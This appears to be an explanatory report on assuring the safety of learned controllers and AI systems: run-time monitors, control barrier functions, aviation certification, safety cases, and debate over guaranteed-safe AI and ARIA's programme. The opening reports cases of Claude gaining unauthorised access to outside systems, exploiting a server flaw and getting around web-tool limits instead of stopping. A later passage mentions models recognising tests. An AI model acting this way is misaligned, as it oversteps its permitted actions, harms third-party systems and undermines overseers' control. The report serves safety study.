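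That count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because most of those runs probably had no connection through which an incident could occur.

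In all four cases, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These incidents are weaker evidence about whether the models respect limits than the July replays, where the summary identified the maintainer as real. They show more clearly than the replays that the isolation of a test environment is an engineering assumption that can fail, like the guaranteed minimum braking in a cruise-control proof.

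A later review also found problems outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

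This evidence is observational, like the Waymo incident reports. It shows that such actions happen during ordinary work such as web research and filling in forms. But it covers only the cases Anthropic noticed, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many comparable tasks Claude completed properly.

In most of the cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to the Korean-language summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. Evaluators can specify these in their own tasks, but the company notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

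## Safety arguments that combine proofs, monitors and tests

Engineers can't prove what commands a language model will send to a car, but they can prove properties of ordinary software placed between the model and the brakes. In run-time assurance, a verified monitor checks the commands of an unverified controller and switches to a verified backup if a command could lead to an unsafe state. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

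### When the backup takes over

The monitor has to act while the backup can still help. Engineers therefore start from the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. In each cycle, the monitor works as follows:

1. It computes all the states the system could pass through before the next check if the command goes ahead.
2. If all of these states are recoverable, it lets the command through.
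3. Otherwise, it switches to the backup.

A system that starts in the recoverable set then stays safe, by the same induction as in the braking proof. In that proof, the backup is full braking, and at 20 m/s the car may accelerate only if it has at least 42.8 metres of clear road ahead. The argument does not depend on the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

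Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the learned controller may go straight back to the edge of the set of recoverable states, and control will keep switching. The usual rule is to wait until the system is well inside the set.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best-known operating record for such a system comes from one that monitors human pilots instead of a neural network. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself.

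Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 m/s and needs one second to roll upright, during which it loses 200 metres. If the pull-up then reduces the rate of descent by 40 m/s every second, the aircraft loses another 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres. The monitor checks the height ten times a second, and the aircraft can descend 20 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to take over if the height is below 200 + 500 + 20 = 720 metres.

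In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots until the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody ran a controlled trial, but these cases are convincing because the flight data show an aircraft heading for the ground and a pilot not reacting.

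The developers of Auto GCAS gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to avoiding collisions. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting their low flying, so Auto GCAS acts as late as it can and may fail to prevent some collisions. It has the structure of run-time assurance but no complete proof, because its developers relied mainly on simulation and flight tests.

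Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned agents also flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, on 21 test flights for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, with safety pilots on board the X-62A as backup. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, that would only show that the takeover rate was probably below one in seven flights. The flights also did not all test the same software, because programmers changed more than 100,000 lines during the campaign. The argument that the flights were safe therefore depended mostly on the safety pilots and the limits placed on the agent.

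### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A sudden switch to full braking is unpleasant and often unnecessary. With a control barrier function, a monitor can correct a command by just enough to keep it safe. The function h measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside, which is the opposite sign from the barrier certificate in the braking proof. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

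h′ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never becomes negative. Of all the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for.

For the braking car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/2b. If the car accelerates at rate a, then h′ = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

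a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With brakes of 5 m/s², a speed of 20 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 80 metres but holds the car at constant speed at 60 metres. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. As long as h is not negative, the limit never requires more than full braking, so the car can always meet it. The formula assumes continuous correction, so a computer that updates ten times a second needs slightly more distance than the table gives.

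For a plant whose equations are linear in the command, the condition is a linear inequality, and a computer can find the closest allowed command very quickly. The hard part is finding h. If h ignores actuator limits, it may require a correction the motors cannot deliver, and the guarantee then fails when the system needs it.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as h, but proving that it meets the barrier conditions over the whole state space may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor computes a region containing the states the system could reach in the next few seconds, and a verifier tests the barrier conditions only in that region. If the conditions might fail there, the monitor issues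 a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe.

For example, a grid needs far fewer points to cover a single path than to cover the whole state space. The actual reduction is smaller, because nobody knows the path in advance and the monitor has to check a region around it.

Timing is part of their theorem. Suppose the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe is a full stop, which takes 4 seconds from 20 m/s when braking at 5 m/s². Each check must then finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the 4.2 seconds after the observation. The extra 0.2 seconds are needed because a result can arrive 0.1 seconds after the observation and must remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next result. If the region always contains the true motion and the verifier is correct, the absence of a warning means the certificate holds for at least the next 4 seconds.

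Henzinger and colleagues applied the method to a satellite approaching another spacecraft. They report that the monitor, which does not need access to the controller, detected violations with little overhead. But the monitor finds flaws during the mission, when the only remedy is the fail-safe, whereas attempting a proof before the mission gives engineers time to retrain. A satellite with a poor certificate could also be safe but never dock.

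### What a monitor depends on

All these guarantees hold only if the monitor's estimate of the state is accurate. Suppose a sensor always overstates the distance to the obstacle by 2 metres. The filter then brakes 2 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). If engineers know that the error is never larger than 2 metres, they can add 2 metres to the required distance. That may be reasonable for a radar, but when a neural network that processes camera images misses a pedestrian altogether, the error has no useful limit. If the monitor uses the same network as the controller, both will miss the same pedestrian.

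A separate distance sensor helps with obstacles but would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, because no sensor directly measures whether a lane is closed. Cones, signs and hand signals must first be converted into a state that the monitor can check, and learned perception currently does most of this conversion.

The plant model can also be wrong, for example when the road is wet. A safe backup must exist as well. An F-16 in a dive can usually pull up into open sky, but a car in the middle lane of a freeway has no single manoeuvre that is always safe.

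Monitors for language-model agents are easiest to verify when the rule concerns something a program can read directly. For example, an engineer could prove that an agent connects only to addresses on a list. That would block many kinds of attack on strangers' computers, but a site on the list may accept both honest contributions and malicious code, which can't be distinguished by checking the address.

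### What aviation certifiers ask for

The aviation software standard DO-178C and its European equivalent, EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, sort programs by how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, most of which tie evidence to written requirements. Developers derive the software's requirements from the aircraft's, refine them into a design and then into code, and record the links in both directions. They must test every requirement and trace every piece of code to a requirement that explains why it is there.

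At that level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "disengage if the radar fails or the driver brakes", three tests are enough: one with neither condition, one with only the radar failure and one with only the braking. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, engineers have to find out why. The cause may be a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

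Code coverage and requirements tracing work poorly for trained weights. The program that runs a neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and one or two inputs may exercise every line of it. An engineer can then reach full coverage in a few milliseconds and learn almost nothing about the 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network. Engineers can write requirements for the network as a whole and test it against them, but they cannot trace those requirements to individual weights or use them to explain why one weight is 0.37 and not 0.52.

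SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) sets out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, so it is misleading for the European standards body EUROCAE to describe such a network as "fundamentally non-deterministic", in contrast to other avionics software. These networks are difficult because nobody can explain their outputs in terms of the requirements.

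#### New standards for machine learning

SAE and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on the problem since 2019. Its main product is a process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Slides for a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The seventh draft then went out for open consultation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. EUROCAE plans two companion reports for the end of June 2027, one with supporting information and one on the remaining gaps for reinforcement learning. Guidance for controllers that learn by trial and error will therefore come later than guidance for image classifiers.

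The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance for lower-autonomy uses of AI in 2024 and its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI whose weights stay fixed in service from AI that keeps learning, and proposes to start with lower-risk uses.

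EASA's guidance moves much of the traceability from code to data. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and check that the network behaves the same way on the flight computer as it did during training. This is sensible, but most of the resulting evidence is statistical, so like other testing, it cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

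Run-time assurance lets developers apply the strictest requirements to a monitor and backup, and weaker ones to the network, if those two components keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice for this approach, F3269, for aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. The approach works only where a simple backup can take over the task, so it suits collision avoidance better than finding a runway by camera.

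### Arguing from mixed evidence

A safety case combines the proof about the monitor, the brake measurements and the road tests into one structured argument. It starts from a claim about the whole system, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. British law has required safety cases for offshore platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

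In this invented example, a learned cruise controller drives a car that has a monitor of the kind described above. The safety claim is that the car rarely hits a stationary obstacle.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Upper bound per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No crash if the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², the measured distance is at most 2 m too high and every check runs on time | Proof | – |
| The brakes fall short | None in 300,000 trips | 1 in 100,000 |
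| The measured distance is more than 2 m too high | None in 150,000 trips | 1 in 50,000 |
| A check runs late | None in 3 million trips | 1 in 1 million |

A crash requires at least one of the three failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their bounds, or about 1 in 32,000 trips. Adding the bounds is valid even if the failures tend to happen together. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the three together have at least 85% confidence.

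Testing the whole car would give the same bound after about 97,000 trips without a crash. That may be less work for a single controller, but engineers would have to restart the count each time they retrained it. They can keep using the brake and sensor records as long as the new controller doesn't change where or how hard the car brakes. They can also collect those records from ordinary cars before the learned controller exists.

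The most serious weakness in a safety case is often a hazard that it omits. The table leaves out pedestrians who step into the road, and more data on brakes would not reveal the omission. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

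The parts of an argument can also be inconsistent. Zou points out that the perception system, the simulator, the run-time monitor and the safety case may each contain a different interpretation of uncertainty or of the operating limits. In the example, the proof might measure distance from the front bumper, while the sensor data might measure it from the radar unit behind the bumper. Both could be correct, but the combined argument would be wrong by the distance between the bumper and the radar.

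Tang (2026) writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that when an AI company publishes a safety case, nobody outside the company can confirm that it describes the system they are using, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang compares this with software whose published builds anyone can reproduce and identify by a numerical fingerprint. A fingerprint would show which system the evidence belongs to, but not whether the evidence is good enough.

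### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring this style of argument to much more capable AI. Several of the 17 authors had worked on the problems described earlier, including Sanjit Seshia on verified AI, Clark Barrett on Reluplex and Christian Szegedy on adversarial inputs. Their proposal has three components:

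- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof for all inputs, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. But the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, even if that means including some that cannot happen. The braking theorem has the same three components on a small scale. Covering every relevant effect is far harder for a system that writes emails and runs programs.

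Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. Testers may miss serious failures, a developer could hide a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, and a system might recognise that it is being tested. They note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. The agent evaluations of 2026 support the point about test recognition, since nobody could tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from recognising the tests.

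Two of their other examples are weaker. They suggest that a million miles without an intervention probably puts a car's failure rate below one in a million miles. But by the 3/n rule, that record only puts the rate below three in a million miles, with 95% confidence. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after theory improved. Theory surely helped, but so did better steel, inspections and generous safety margins. Engineers also don't prove that a bridge will never fall down, only calculate that it can carry its expected loads with a margin.

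#### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical objects. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could derive what will happen, and nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. One much-discussed proposal is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make a dangerous sequence. The critics say that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. They add that no drone or car comes with a proof that it won't cause harm, even though such a proof would have obvious commercial value.

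Advocates reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model used only to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. They also say that the DNA machine would not have to predict harm, because a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else.

Engineering practice supports the first reply for systems whose disturbances have physical limits. The ACAS X theorems, for example, cover a range of pilot responses and still helped to find advice worth investigating. But cautious limits reduce performance, as they did for the car that had to assume wet-road braking in dry weather. Nobody has found limits on human behaviour in general that are both safe and useful.

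The approved list answers the DNA objection well, but it does so by making the claim much narrower. Somebody might still join approved fragments into something harmful outside the machine. The list also relies on the board's judgment of which sequences are safe, so the proof no longer covers the biology.

The critics are right that no proof can unconditionally guarantee an outcome in the physical world. The same is true of every stability proof for an aircraft, yet engineers find those proofs useful because they can measure the conditions the proofs depend on. The objection is strongest against plans to cover powerful general-purpose systems. Some advocates concede that the method is poorly suited to making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open, and propose using it for power grids and supply chains instead. That scope is reasonable, but it excludes many of the systems that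 made the guarantees seem urgent.

#### Does the difficulty just move?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for randomised software tests, and likes formal methods. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he considers models with billions of weights far too large to verify, and dismisses proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. He says of the world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because developers would still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time examining specific threats.

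He was right about the weights. After two more years of progress, the verifiers in the 2026 competition still proved only narrow properties of much smaller networks. But he goes too far in dismissing proofs with exact numbers, since rounding matters mainly for inputs close to a boundary. Advocates mostly avoid the weights anyway. They propose a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that lets an action through only with a proof that it meets the specification. This is run-time assurance again, which works without knowledge of the network.

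Advocates defend their use of a world model by arguing that every approach to safety makes assumptions about reality, and that theirs at least writes them down where others can inspect them. Past proofs suggest that it can help a lot to move a difficulty to where engineers can test or measure it. In the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, most of the remaining bugs were in a small amount of code that engineers could test. The braking proof turns a question about every possible controller into a measurement of brakes and sensors. But a written assumption can still be false, as was Boeing's assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would react.

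Run-time monitors are compatible with a guarantee, although some critics also find it odd to plan for both. The guarantee holds while the world stays within the model's assumptions, and the monitor is meant to detect departures from them.

#### Will AI help in time?

The critics expected AI to be good at writing proofs, but doubted that it would help with models and specifications before it was too late. So far they look right on both points. The proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 would have taken human experts many years, but Lim and colleagues concluded from the same work that deciding what to prove had become the bottleneck. There has been no comparable advance in writing trustworthy models of hospitals, markets or people.

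Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Some advocates want to restrict powerful AI to answering formal questions. He thinks this restriction would not last, because anyone can ask such a tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. To prevent this, a gatekeeper would have to control every way the answers could affect the world, including through the person who reads them.

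### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a gatekeeper for AI in safety-critical work. The original plan included £18 million for a team to develop the necessary machine learning. It also included tests in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

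ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later also cancelled the planned second phase of trials with physical systems and moved its effort to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from being openly available.

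Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Her revised plan of May 2026 puts the £18 million into open-source tools that many AI agents could use to write models and proofs together. The plan cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can keep intruders out of a vehicle's software, but it does not show that anyone can prove how a learned agent will control the vehicle.

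By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offers each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million to build a product that AI verifies and a separate team then attacks. In August, ARIA listed 15 of 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. Together, the theory projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models and specifications.

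The most concrete result for physical operations concerns medicine supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. The work is still at an early stage, and a supply chain model is reliable only if its assumptions about suppliers and customers are accurate.

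ARIA had written that the programme's success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". In October 2026, its programme page described no such demonstration. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence for the critics, because ARIA gives strategic reasons for cancelling the physical trials and reports no failed attempt to model a physical system. But their objections remain unanswered. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
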